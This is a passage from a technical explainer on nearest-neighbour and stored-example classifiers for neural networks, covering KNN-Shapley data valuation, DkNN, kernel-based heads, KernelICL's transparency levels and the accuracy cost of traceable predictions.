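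When a removal set contains only one or two records, their labels are worth checking, because a single labelling error could have decided the prediction. All of these results come from deleting records only from the memory. The encoder had already been trained on every training record and stayed unchanged.

### What a record is worth

In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to divide money among the people who supply training data. One motivation was a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer pays to train a model on them, and the patients receive the payment. To decide each patient's share, the researchers used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns together.

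The method needs a measure of how useful any subset of the records would be. For a query whose correct label is known, Jia and colleagues used the correct label's share of the k votes:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big(\text{number of the } \min(k,|S|) \text{ nearest records in } S \text{ with the correct label}\big)$$

Now imagine that the records enter an empty memory one at a time, in random order. Each record gets credit for the change in v when it enters. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

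$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here D is the memory and N is the number of records in it. The records' values add up to the usefulness of the full memory. Records that always make the same difference get the same value, and a record that never makes a difference gets zero. The values for several queries can be added or averaged. Jia and colleagues chose the Shapley value because no other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

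For most classifiers, an exact calculation is hopeless because the number of subsets doubles with every record. For k-NN with an equal vote, Jia and colleagues found a shortcut. Number the records from nearest to farthest, and let c_i be 1 if record i has the correct label and 0 if not. Then, for a memory of at least k records:

$$s_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{k}\cdot\frac{\min(k,i)}{i}$$

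The shortcut works because records i and i + 1 are next to each other in order of distance. If each were added on its own to the same subset of the other records, either both would get a vote or neither would, and both would displace the same record, so only their labels can make a difference. The fraction min(k, i)/i is the chance that fewer than k nearer records have entered before them, which means they can still get a vote. Once the records are sorted by distance, the calculation takes one pass through the list.

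If A is the correct label in the six-record example, the calculation starts with record 6, which gets 1/6 = 0.17. Record 5 has the wrong label, so it gets 1/6 − (1/3)(3/5) = −0.03. Record 4 has the same label as record 5, so it gets the same value. Record 3 gets −0.03 + 1/3 = 0.30. Subtracting 1/3 then gives −0.03 for record 2, and adding it back gives 0.30 for record 1.

| Record | Label | Vote weight | Prediction after deleting it | Shapley value |
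|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.33 | B | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | 0.33 | A | −0.03 |
| 3 | A | 0.33 | B | 0.30 |
| 4 | B | 0 | A | −0.03 |
| 5 | B | 0 | A | −0.03 |
| 6 | A | 0 | A | 0.17 |

The unrounded values add up to 0.67, A's share of the vote. Record 6 gets a quarter of that total even though it did not vote. In half of all orders, it is among the first three records to enter, while a vote is still available, and it adds a correct vote worth 1/3. In the other half, three nearer records are already there and it adds nothing. Its value is therefore half of 1/3, or 1/6.

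Record 6 also explains the small negative values. Each B record lowers v only when it enters fourth and displaces record 6 from the vote, which happens in one order out of ten.

Shapley values therefore don't show which records the classifier used. Records 2 and 4 have the same value, although only record 2 voted. The values also depend on the correct label, so nobody can calculate them for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown. If the correct label in the example were B, the values would be −0.13, 0.20, −0.13, 0.20, 0.20 and 0. Shapley values are useful for judging a record's worth across many queries with known answers, for example to decide how much to pay its owner or whether to keep it.

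### Disputes over distant records

Wang and Jia (2023) revised this measure of usefulness in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. They point out that the original divides by k even when the memory holds fewer than k records. A memory with one correct record and k = 3 scores only 1/3, although a real classifier would give the correct label the whole vote. Their version divides by the number of records that actually vote and scores an empty memory as a random guess. A wrong record now lowers the score when it enters early, because it dilutes the votes of the correct ones. In the example, the value of each B record drops from −0.03 to −0.20. On most of the datasets they tested, the revised values were better at finding mislabelled records.

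Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, object to the credit that KNN-Shapley gives distant records, because it comes from stored sets of only a handful of records, which nobody would use in practice. In an experiment with 10,000 training sentences from film reviews, 1,452 had negative values, and removing them raised k-NN's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Another 4,548 had positive values but belonged to blocks of records whose removal also improved the classifier. Removing those as well raised accuracy to 89.8%, so a positive value did not guarantee that a record was useful.

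Their remedy gives the T farthest records a value of zero and starts the calculation at the next farthest, which amounts to running the original formula without those T records. With T = 3, records 1 and 3 in the example, the two that voted for A, each get a value of 0.33, equal to their vote weights. The other records get zero.

Zhang and colleagues use another measure from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which averages a record's contribution over all subsets of the other records, counting each subset equally. Most subsets of a large memory contain about half of its records, so very small subsets have little effect on the average. With 100 records and k = 5, the farthest record is among the five nearest only when fewer than five others are present. If records are added in random order, it has a 5% chance of entering that early. But only about 6 in 10^24 subsets of the other 99 records contain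 fewer than five.

Their measure of usefulness is also stricter: a subset scores 1 if the correct class wins outright and 0 otherwise.

| Record | Label | Original Shapley value | Revised usefulness | Three farthest set to zero | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 2 | B | −0.03 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 3 | A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | B | −0.03 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.22 |
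| 5 | B | −0.03 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 6 | A | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |

Record 6 has a nonzero Banzhaf value because there are only six records, but Banzhaf values are better at excluding irrelevant records in larger memories. When Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels in a remote corner of a small dataset, the new points had Banzhaf values of zero and the original points kept theirs. The original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. In a data market that pays by Shapley value, somebody could submit worthless records and collect part of the payment. However, Banzhaf values do not add up to the total, so they need rescaling before anyone can use them to divide money.

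Whether a method counts vote shares or only wins also matters for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the training labels and looked for them among the lowest-valued records. They found many more of the flipped labels with Shapley values based on vote shares than with methods that count only wins. But correcting the first few records flagged by vote shares often left accuracy unchanged, since a mislabelled record surrounded by correct ones rarely decides a vote. The records flagged by counting wins were not always mislabelled, but flipping their labels improved accuracy considerably. An expert with time to check only a few dozen records would therefore gain more from checking those flagged by counting wins.

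### Weighted votes and sampling

The shortcut by Jia and colleagues works only when all votes count equally. For votes weighted by distance, their best exact method took time proportional to N^k for N stored records and k neighbours, which is impractical even for k = 5. Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, reduced this to N² for classifiers judged only on whether the right class wins, provided the weights are rounded to a fixed set of levels. Lyu and Peng's method takes time nearly proportional to N and also covers vote shares and numerical predictions. With k = 5 and 100,000 stored records, it takes 8.5 seconds per query.

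The usual alternative is to sample some of the possible orders and average the results. Lyu and Peng gave sampling the same computing time as their exact method and compared the two rankings of the records on a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With ten test queries, agreement fell from 0.93 for 150 records to 0.34 for 100,000. Two sampling runs also disagreed about a large share of the top 10% of records. A contributor whose payment depends on such a ranking could therefore get a different amount if someone reran the program.

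Exact values now take little enough computation that people use them for other models too. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) describes substituting a k-NN classifier for the model a buyer wants to train and using the k-NN values to estimate what each record is worth to that model. This assumes that both models benefit from the same records.

Publishing the values can also reveal information about other people's data, because each record's value depends on the rest of the dataset (*Threshold KNN-Shapley*, 2023). In the six-record example, changing record 4's label from B to A lowers record 1's original Shapley value from 0.30 to 0.22. The owner of record 1 would notice the smaller payment and could infer that someone else's record had changed.

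## How does a neural network come to decide by stored examples?

In an ordinary neural network, the earlier layers turn the query into an embedding, f(q), and the final layer computes a score for each class from that embedding:

$$h(q) = W f(q) + b, \qquad P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{h_c(q)}}{\sum_{j} e^{h_j(q)}}$$

The softmax formula on the right turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the numbers in W and b, and the formula contains no stored records.

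A network can decide by stored examples if a vote among training records replaces its final layer. Some designers make this change after training, which leaves the encoder unchanged. Others make it before training, so that training adjusts the encoder to improve the vote's answers.

### Adding a vote to a trained network

Su and colleagues call the k-NN classifier in their removal experiment a "wrapper box", because it is a transparent classifier wrapped around an existing network. They trace the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed in 1999 using the activity of a small network's hidden units as features for a nearest-neighbour search or a decision tree. To build a wrapper box, the designer trains a network as usual, runs every training record through it once more and stores the output of the second-to-last layer. A language model produces a separate list of numbers for each word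 or word fragment, so Su and colleagues average these lists to get one embedding for the whole text.

In each of the three classifiers they put on top of the embeddings, a group of records G(q) votes with equal weights:

$$w_i(q) = \begin{cases} 1/|G(q)| & \text{if record } i \text{ is in } G(q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For k-NN, G(q) is the k nearest records. For the decision tree, it is all the training records in the query's leaf, and for the clustering version, it is the whole nearest cluster. Some records in a leaf may be quite far from the query, since they only need to have the same results as the query on the tree's yes-or-no tests of the embedding. With ToxiGen's 6,980 training records and two clusters, a record's vote weight averages about 0.03%, and all queries in the same cluster have the same trace.

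Once built, the tree and the clusters can make predictions without the training records, because each leaf or cluster only needs to keep its majority label. The system needs to store the records only to explain its predictions. Showing a cluster's centre instead would not help, because the centre is an average of embeddings and doesn't correspond to any actual text.

A wrapper box and the network inside it use the same embedding but can make different predictions, so the wrapper box explains only its own. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of prediction for TabICL, a network that classifies rows of data tables. Across 49 datasets, a vote among the five nearest records in TabICL's last layer matched TabICL's own prediction for 93.6% of queries. Because the two can differ, neighbours shown next to the network's own predictions are only a post hoc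 explanation.

### The choice of layer

Every layer of a network produces an embedding, so the designer has to choose one. Dong and colleagues proposed EBE-DNN, a k-NN vote in which each neighbour has weight 1/k and the embedding can come from any layer. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network with 20 convolutional layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They then froze the network and tested the vote at each of the 20 layers with several values of k. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

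The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than k did. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than ResNet18 at every layer but one, whatever the value of k. The best layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were in the middle of the network, though the researchers had expected the deepest layers to do best. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours of a test image came from several different classes.

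The drop at layer 15 may come from the design of ResNet18. The network is built from blocks, and the last layer of each block computes only a correction, which the network then adds to the block's input. In Dong and colleagues' numbering, layer 15 is the last layer of a block, so its output doesn't include the block's input. Layers 16 and 19 are each the first layer of a block, so they work from the full sum. If this is the cause, the choice between two adjacent layers can matter more than how deep they are in the network.

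The choice of layer also determines which neighbours a user sees. Dong and colleagues traced one test image, a blue car on a white background, through the network. In the first few layers, its neighbours had similar colours but often different shapes. In the middle layers, they were mostly cars with a similar bonnet, headlights and visible tyres. In the deepest layers, some looked quite unlike the test image, sharing little with it beyond wheels and the general form of a land vehicle. A k-NN vote at any of these layers would have a faithful trace, but a person would probably find the prediction more convincing if shown the middle-layer neighbours rather than the deep ones.

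In TabICL, the choice of layer matters less. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that the five-neighbour vote agreed with the network on 88.5% of queries when distances were measured at the first of 12 layers, rising gradually to 93.6% at the last. Even with distances between the raw inputs, agreement was 81.7%.

### A vote at every layer

Instead of choosing a single layer, the DkNN classifier in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the k nearest training records separately at each of the network's l layers and collects k × l labels. Papernot and McDaniel argue that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved it away from its real class and towards another. A user can look for that layer by checking where the neighbours' labels change.

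DkNN gives each candidate class c a nonconformity score, which is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(q, c) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\, i \in N_\lambda(q) : y_i \neq c \,\}\big|$$

Here N_λ(q) is the set of k neighbours at layer λ. To judge whether a score is high, DkNN uses a calibration set of labelled examples held out of training. It computes each calibration example's score for its correct label. The p-value of class c is the fraction of these scores that are at least as high as the query's score for c. DkNN predicts the class with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

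Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5. Of the 15 neighbor labels, 12 are "cat" and 3 are "dog". A candidate label's score is the number of neighbor labels that differ from it, so the query scores 3 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". Ten calibration examples have scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 13. Three of them score at least 3 and one scores at least 12, so the p-values are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". DkNN predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3. The training records give "dog" little support, but they also support "cat" less than they support the labels of most calibration examples.

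A lower score never leads to a lower p-value. Apart from ties, DkNN therefore predicts the class with the most votes across all layers, and a record's vote weight is

$$w_i(q) = \frac{\text{number of layers at which record } i \text{ is a neighbour}}{k\,l}$$

Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75, so in a four-layer network the trace could include up to 300 different records. The calibration examples do not vote, but checking the credibility score also requires them.

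The credibility score is useful because a k-NN vote always finds k neighbours, however strange the query. Papernot and McDaniel tested distorted images and images that belonged to none of the training classes. On these, DkNN's credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary network assigned its predictions probabilities of 20% to 50%. However, the score depends only on the neighbours' labels, not on their distance from the query, so a strange image whose distant neighbours all shared a label would still get high credibility.

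### Training the encoder through the vote

In all the systems so far, the encoder learned its embeddings for a softmax layer that no longer makes the prediction. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, remove the softmax before training. In its place, every training record votes, with a weight that falls steeply with distance:

$$w_i(q) = \frac{e^{-\lVert h(q) - h(x_i) \rVert^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert h(q) - h(x_j) \rVert^2}}$$

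This is a kernel classifier of the kind that Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964, except that it measures distance between learned embeddings. Comparing records with the whole training set at each training step would take too long, so Card and colleagues split the records into small batches and predict each record's label from the other records in its batch. They exclude the record itself because its distance from itself is zero, so its own label would usually win. Training changes the encoder to raise the probability of the correct label. After training, the classifier predicts from the whole training set.

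In the six-record example, with distances from 1 to 6 and the labels A, B, A, B, B and A, this formula gives 95.2% of the vote weight to record 1, 4.7% to record 2 and 0.03% to record 3. The trace includes all six records, but record 1 almost entirely determines the result.

Deletion also works differently than in k-NN. No new record enters the vote, since all of them are already in it, and the remaining weights grow in proportion. If record i has label A, deleting it changes A's share from p to

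$$\frac{p - w_i}{1 - w_i}$$

Deleting record 1 leaves record 2 with 99.3% of the vote, so the prediction changes to B. Deleting record 3 changes almost nothing, although it changed the prediction in the equal vote with k = 3. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022) puts the same kind of vote on top of any image network and defines a "support influence function" that measures how much a single record affects a given prediction.

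Dividing by the sum of the weights hides how far away the records are. If all six were 3 units further from the query, record 1's share would rise to 99.99%, even though its undivided weight would fall from 0.37 to about 0.0000001. Card and colleagues therefore compute their credibility score by adding up the undivided weights for the predicted class and comparing the total with the totals for a calibration set. Unlike DkNN's score, theirs falls when the query is far from everything in the memory.

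They also show the undivided weights to the user. One easy question from the programming site Stack Overflow was about the web software Drupal. Its three nearest records were all about Drupal and had weights of 0.994. For a question about Ajax, the nearest records were about Matlab, Apache and Excel, with weights of 0.214, 0.133 and 0.130. A user can see from either the labels or the weights that the second prediction has little support.

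The designer can also choose how many numbers the embedding has. With two, a user can see all the stored examples on a flat map, with the query in its exact position, but the classifier is less accurate on Fashion-MNIST.

### Records with settings of their own

In Card and colleagues' classifier, two records at the same distance from the query always have the same vote weight. NN-kNN, a design from 2024, also learns how much each record should count and how far its influence should reach. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, revised it to work with an encoder. The revised version predicts as follows:

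1. It draws a sample of stored records from each class.
2. The encoder computes the embeddings of the query and the sampled records.
3. For each record i, the classifier takes the difference from the query on every feature j of the embedding, multiplies it by a learned importance u_ij and adds up the results. The total is the distance d_i.
4. It turns the distance into an activation between 0 and 1, using a learned reach b_i.
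5. It multiplies the activation by a learned strength v_i, and the record contributes the result to its class.
6. The class with the largest total wins.

The activation in step 4 and the resulting vote weight are

$$a_i(q) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{8}{B}\big(b_i - d_i(q)\big) - 4\right), \qquad w_i(q) = \frac{v_i\, a_i(q)}{\sum_j v_j\, a_j(q)}$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (The formula for w_i assumes that no strength is negative.) B is the average distance from a record to its k-th nearest neighbour, and every reach starts at that value. At the start, a record identical to the query has an activation of 0.98. At half the distance B it has 0.5, and at B only 0.02. Training can then widen the reach of one record and narrow that of another.

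An artificial dataset with two features, x and y, shows why the importance of a feature may need to vary from record to record. Only x determines the class when x is below 100, and only y does otherwise. NN-kNN reached 76% accuracy with a single set of importances for all records, and 92% with four sets to combine. It learned one set that ignored x and another that ignored y. The 2024 version could also store a full set for every record. In the revised version, each record stores only how to mix the shared sets, so with 128 features and four shared sets, it needs four numbers instead of 128.

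The trace of such a prediction is harder to check by eye. A record may affect the prediction more than another that looks just as similar to the query, because training gave it a longer reach or a greater strength. A list of only the most active records can also be misleading. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the classifier correctly labels the film review "I loved looking at this movie" as "positive". The two most active records they show are labelled "very positive" and "negative". Neither has the predicted label, so other records must have decided the result.

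Ye and colleagues compared an encoder trained together with NN-kNN against one trained earlier with a softmax and then frozen. On CIFAR-10, joint training gave 68.8% accuracy, while NN-kNN on the frozen encoder gave 58.5%. A plain k-NN vote on the same frozen encoder did better than that, at 64.7%. On two-class film reviews, NN-kNN was slightly more accurate with the frozen encoder (78.5%) than with joint training (76.3%).

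The image tests used a random sample of 500 or 2,000 records per query. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the image most similar to the query has only a 1% chance of being in a sample of 500. A second run on the same query could have a completely different trace. Each trace would be faithful to its own run, but an auditor could reproduce it only if the system had recorded the sample.

### A path around the records

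The memory is even smaller in the system that La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *Memory Wrap*, attach to image networks. For each step of training or prediction, it draws 100 random training images and computes their embeddings m_1 to m_100. It gives each image a weight according to its cosine similarity to the query's embedding e_q, forms the weighted average of the embeddings and passes the result to a small neural network g, which makes the prediction:

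$$w = \text{sparsemax}\big(\cos(e_q, m_1), \ldots, \cos(e_q, m_{100})\big), \qquad v = \sum_{i} w_i\, m_i, \qquad \text{output} = g(e_q, v)$$

Sparsemax is an alternative to the softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. It subtracts the same number τ from all the similarities and replaces negative results with 0, with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For four images with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, τ is 0.35 and the weights are 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0. The softmax would give 0.35, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.13, so all four images would affect the prediction. Sparsemax therefore leaves a short list of images to show the user. La Rosa and colleagues divide this list into examples, which the network assigns to the same class as the query, and counterfactuals, which it assigns to another class. The counterfactuals hint at what the network might have predicted instead.

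This list is an incomplete explanation because g receives the query's own embedding, e_q, as well as the average, v. g could classify the query from e_q alone, as an ordinary network does. The weights measure how much each image contributed to v, but not how much the prediction depended on v.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested a version, "Only Memory", in which g receives only v. Their results on photographs of house numbers, using an encoder called MobileNet, show that the direct path can matter. With 1,000 training images, accuracy was 66.9% for the full system and 60.6% without the direct path. With 5,000, both versions were about 89% accurate, so the direct path wasn't needed to reach that accuracy, though the full system may still have used it.

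Even "Only Memory" averages the embeddings of the stored images rather than taking a vote over their labels, and g computes the prediction from that average. Because the labels don't appear in the formula, correcting a wrong label on one of the listed images cannot change the prediction unless someone also retrains the network. In a k-NN vote, the correction would count immediately.

### A vote on top of a tabular foundation model

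Unlike the encoders described so far, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL don't need training on data for the task at hand. Their developers train them once on a very large number of synthetic tables. A user then supplies a new table of labelled records and the queries, and the model returns predictions without changing its weights, which is known as in-context learning. The labelled records are therefore present at prediction time, but an opaque final network turns the query's embedding into the answer.

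Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, trained an in-context learning model, SoftKNN-ICL, to act as a nearest-neighbour classifier. It predicts by a weighted vote of the stored records' labels, but it embeds queries and stored records differently. A query and an identical record can therefore have different embeddings, so the distance between them has no clear meaning.

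Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, solve this problem in KernelICL, which uses TabICL as its encoder. TabICL attaches labels to the stored records but not to the queries. KernelICL passes the records through the last stage of the encoder a second time, as if they were queries, and uses the embeddings from this second pass. A query and an identical record then have the same embedding, h. The second pass can nearly double the encoding time for a large table.

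KernelICL offers three formulas for the vote weights. In the first two, the system divides the results by their sum:

$$\text{dot product: } w_i \propto e^{\gamma\, h(q) \cdot h(x_i)} \qquad \text{Gaussian: } w_i \propto e^{-\gamma \lVert h(q) - h(x_i) \rVert^2} \qquad k\text{-NN: } w_i = \tfrac{1}{k} \text{ for the } k \text{ nearest}$$

γ controls how strongly the vote concentrates on the most similar records. With the dot product, the nearest record does not always get the largest weight. If the query's embedding is (1, 0), a record at (2, 0) gets more weight than a record at (1, 0), even though the second record's embedding is identical to the query's. The Gaussian formula always gives the largest weight to a record with the same embedding as the query.

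The researchers trained the encoder further on 320,000 synthetic tables, with the vote in place. The k-NN version reuses the encoder from the Gaussian version because k-NN either includes a record or excludes it, and gradient descent cannot train an encoder through such a rule. On 55 datasets, all three versions came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable model with an opaque final network.

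Using a well-known collection of diabetes records, Miftachov and colleagues measured how far each test patient's five neighbours were from that patient on each of eight features, relative to the average over all eight. With ordinary k-NN, the figure for blood glucose was 1.21, so the neighbours matched the patient less closely on glucose than on the average feature. With KernelICL's learned distance, it was 0.59. The figure for body mass index fell from 1.17 to 0.81, while the figure for skin thickness rose from 0.71 to 1.18. A doctor looking at KernelICL's neighbours would therefore see patients who match on the features that medical research links most closely to diabetes.

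KernelICL's predictions come entirely from the vote, but the stored labels can also affect them through the encoder, which reads all the labels before it computes any of the embeddings used in the vote. A record with no vote weight can therefore still change the prediction by changing where the encoder places the query. Finding out what happens when a record is deleted or relabelled requires running the whole table through the encoder again, whereas with a fixed encoder it is enough to repeat the vote.

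In principle, the encoder could determine the class by itself and place the query among records of that class, so the vote would only confirm the result. The diabetes neighbours might look much the same in that case, since patients with the same predicted class tend to have similar glucose levels.

### Four levels of transparency

Miftachov and colleagues rank classifiers by how much structure they impose on the prediction:

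- Level 0, opaque: the prediction can be any function of the query and the training data.
- Level 1, mechanistic: the prediction is a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that a user can inspect and that are never negative. Any function of the query, the record and the dataset can set the weights.
- Level 2, geometric: the weight depends on the embeddings of the query and the record, and the same encoder produces both.
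- Level 3, distance-based: the weight depends only on the straight-line distance between the two embeddings and falls as the distance grows.

They place ordinary k-NN at level 3, SoftKNN-ICL at level 1 and their own three versions at levels 2 and 3. The other placements in the table follow from applying their definitions.

| System | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Wrap, with or without the direct path | 0 | A small neural network makes the prediction from embeddings, not from labels |
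| SoftKNN-ICL | 1 | Queries and records have different kinds of embedding |
| NN-kNN | 1 | Each record has its own reach, strength and feature importances |
| Wrapper box with a tree or clusters | 2 | The weight depends on sharing a leaf or cluster, not on distance alone |
| DkNN | 2 | Each layer's vote uses distance, but the total combines several embeddings |
| KernelICL, dot product | 2 | A longer embedding can outweigh a nearer one |
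| Wrapper box with k-NN; EBE-DNN | 3 | The k nearest records vote |
| Deep weighted averaging | 3 | The weight is a decreasing function of distance |
| KernelICL, Gaussian and k-NN | 3 | The weight depends only on distance |

(EBE-DNN and DkNN use cosine similarity, which ranks records in the same order as straight-line distance if all embeddings are first scaled to the same length.)

A network can satisfy the Level 1 definition without using stored records to make its prediction. Suppose an opaque network gives class A a probability of 80% and class B 20%. Somebody could divide 80% of the vote equally among all the stored records labelled A and 20% among those labelled B. The weighted average would match the network's output exactly, which is enough to meet the definition. To judge whether a trace is faithful, a user therefore needs to know that the classifier computed the weights first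 and the prediction from them.

Level 3 rules out this trick in the vote but not in the encoder. An encoder could reduce each input to a single number, the probability that an opaque network assigns to class A. The nearest neighbours would then be the records whose probabilities were closest to the query's, regardless of any other similarity. The vote would meet the definition of level 3, but the opaque network would still have determined nearly everything about the prediction.

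A later version of the KernelICL paper, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, drops the word "interpretable" from the title and makes the narrower claim that the system offers "prediction-layer inspectability". That term fairly describes all the level 3 systems in the table, whose encoders remain opaque.

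## What does traceability cost in accuracy and in length of explanation?

The designer of a stored-example classifier chooses how many records vote on a prediction and how many of those records the user sees. Su and colleagues set out three combinations, each of which gives something up:

| Records that vote | Records the user sees | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | All of them | A short explanation |
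| All the relevant ones | A few of them | Faithfulness |
| A few | The same few | Accuracy |

The complete list of training records behind a prediction can be far too long to read. On ToxiGen, the clustering version of the wrapper box splits the 6,980 training statements into a cluster of 5,180 and a cluster of 1,800. Every statement in the chosen cluster votes on the prediction, so the explanation contains at least 1,800 statements.

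Showing only a few of the neighbours that vote on a prediction shortens the explanation, but the records shown may contradict the prediction. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the query is a statement that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The nearest stored statement makes almost the same point about society and is labelled "harmful", but the k-NN classifier predicts "benign" because the other neighbours outvote it.

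Su and colleagues suggest choosing the displayed records so that most of them have the predicted label. This keeps the display from contradicting the prediction but can hide how close the vote was. Suppose the five neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are labelled harmful, harmful, benign, benign and benign, so the prediction is benign. A display of three records with a benign majority has to leave out at least one of the two nearest.

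Letting only a few records vote keeps the explanation both short and faithful. Several groups have measured how much accuracy this loses.

### Small losses on text

Su and colleagues trained three language models, BART, DeBERTa and Flan-T5, on the task, then applied their wrapper boxes to each. The table shows each model's own accuracy and the change in percentage points when a wrapper box made the predictions instead.

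| Dataset | Language model | Accuracy alone | k-NN, k = 5 | Decision tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI | BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

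With five stored examples voting, accuracy drops by at most 0.77 points. Early tests with k between 1 and 9 gave similar results, so a shorter trace would have lowered accuracy only slightly here.

The encoder is probably the reason. Each language model had already learned the task from the same training records, so its embeddings separate the classes well even without a vote. In DeBERTa's larger ToxiGen cluster, 5,154 of the 5,180 statements are benign, so any five that vote will almost always agree.

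Classifiers with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. The published percentages for the 940 ToxiGen test statements imply that DeBERTa misses 74 of the 284 toxic statements and wrongly flags 88 benign ones, while the k-NN vote misses 90 and wrongly flags 63. The k-NN vote is more accurate because it makes nine fewer mistakes in total, but it would be worse for a website that mainly wants to catch toxic posts. The decision tree misses about 109 toxic statements, although its accuracy is nearly the same as DeBERTa's.

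Su and colleagues doubt that users would notice most of the differences. They cite the information scientist Karen Spärck Jones's rule of thumb that people notice a difference in performance only when it is at least about 5%. All the accuracy changes in the table are smaller than that. However, the share of toxic statements caught falls from 73.9% with DeBERTa to 68.3% with the k-NN vote.

Seven of the 36 comparisons on ToxiGen are statistically significant. Three are gains in precision, the share of flagged statements that are toxic, and four are losses in recall, the share of toxic statements caught. On e-SNLI, 13 of 36 are significant, all losses.

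On ToxiGen, four larger language models that had not been trained on the task reached 56% to 72% accuracy alone and 77% to 82% with a k-NN vote. This comparison gives the vote an advantage, because it could use 6,980 labelled statements while the models alone had none.

Su and colleagues also found that wrapper boxes could do much worse on the raw embeddings of these models, so they first fitted a logistic regression and measured distances between its outputs. With two classes, that output amounts to a single toxicity score, so statements about entirely different groups of people can be neighbours.

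### A larger gap on photographs

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, tested retrieval on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. Their memory holds the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The encoder, DinoV2, learned from unlabeled images, and the researchers did not train it further.

A vote among the nearest photographs reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. A linear classifier, which works like the final layer of an ordinary network, reached 86.3% with the same encoder. The vote therefore made about one more mistake for every 37 photographs.

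Other test sets show how the two methods cope with images unlike those in the memory:

| Test set | Linear classifier | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs | 78.0% | 75.6% | −2.4 |
| ImageNet-ReaL: validation images with revised labels | 89.5% | 87.1% | −2.4 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong | 71.3% | 58.8% | −12.5 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and other depictions | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
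| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 59.3% | 61.5% | +2.2 |

DinoV2's developers reported the linear scores, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the gap. A bigger memory narrowed the gap on four of the five datasets and widened the stored-example classifier's lead on drawings.

Geirhos and colleagues looked at some of the vote's mistakes on ImageNet-A and found the neighbours sensible. For one photograph officially labelled "teddy bear", the vote's answer was a type of fence. Geirhos and colleagues suspect the official labels are often at fault. But the linear classifier was scored against the same labels, so bad labels alone cannot explain the 12.5-point gap between the two methods.

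Photographs with several objects may partly explain the loss of accuracy. When the researchers gave DinoV2 such photographs, the nearest neighbours mostly showed just one of the objects. If a photograph shows a teddy bear and a fence, and its neighbours mostly show fences, the teddy bear class gets few votes. A linear classifier scores every class from the whole embedding, so it may still detect the bear.

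### The encoder matters more than the vote

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two types of encoder on ImageNet photographs without using the labels. One type uses the training method of DINOv3, the successor to DinoV2. It learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. The other is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

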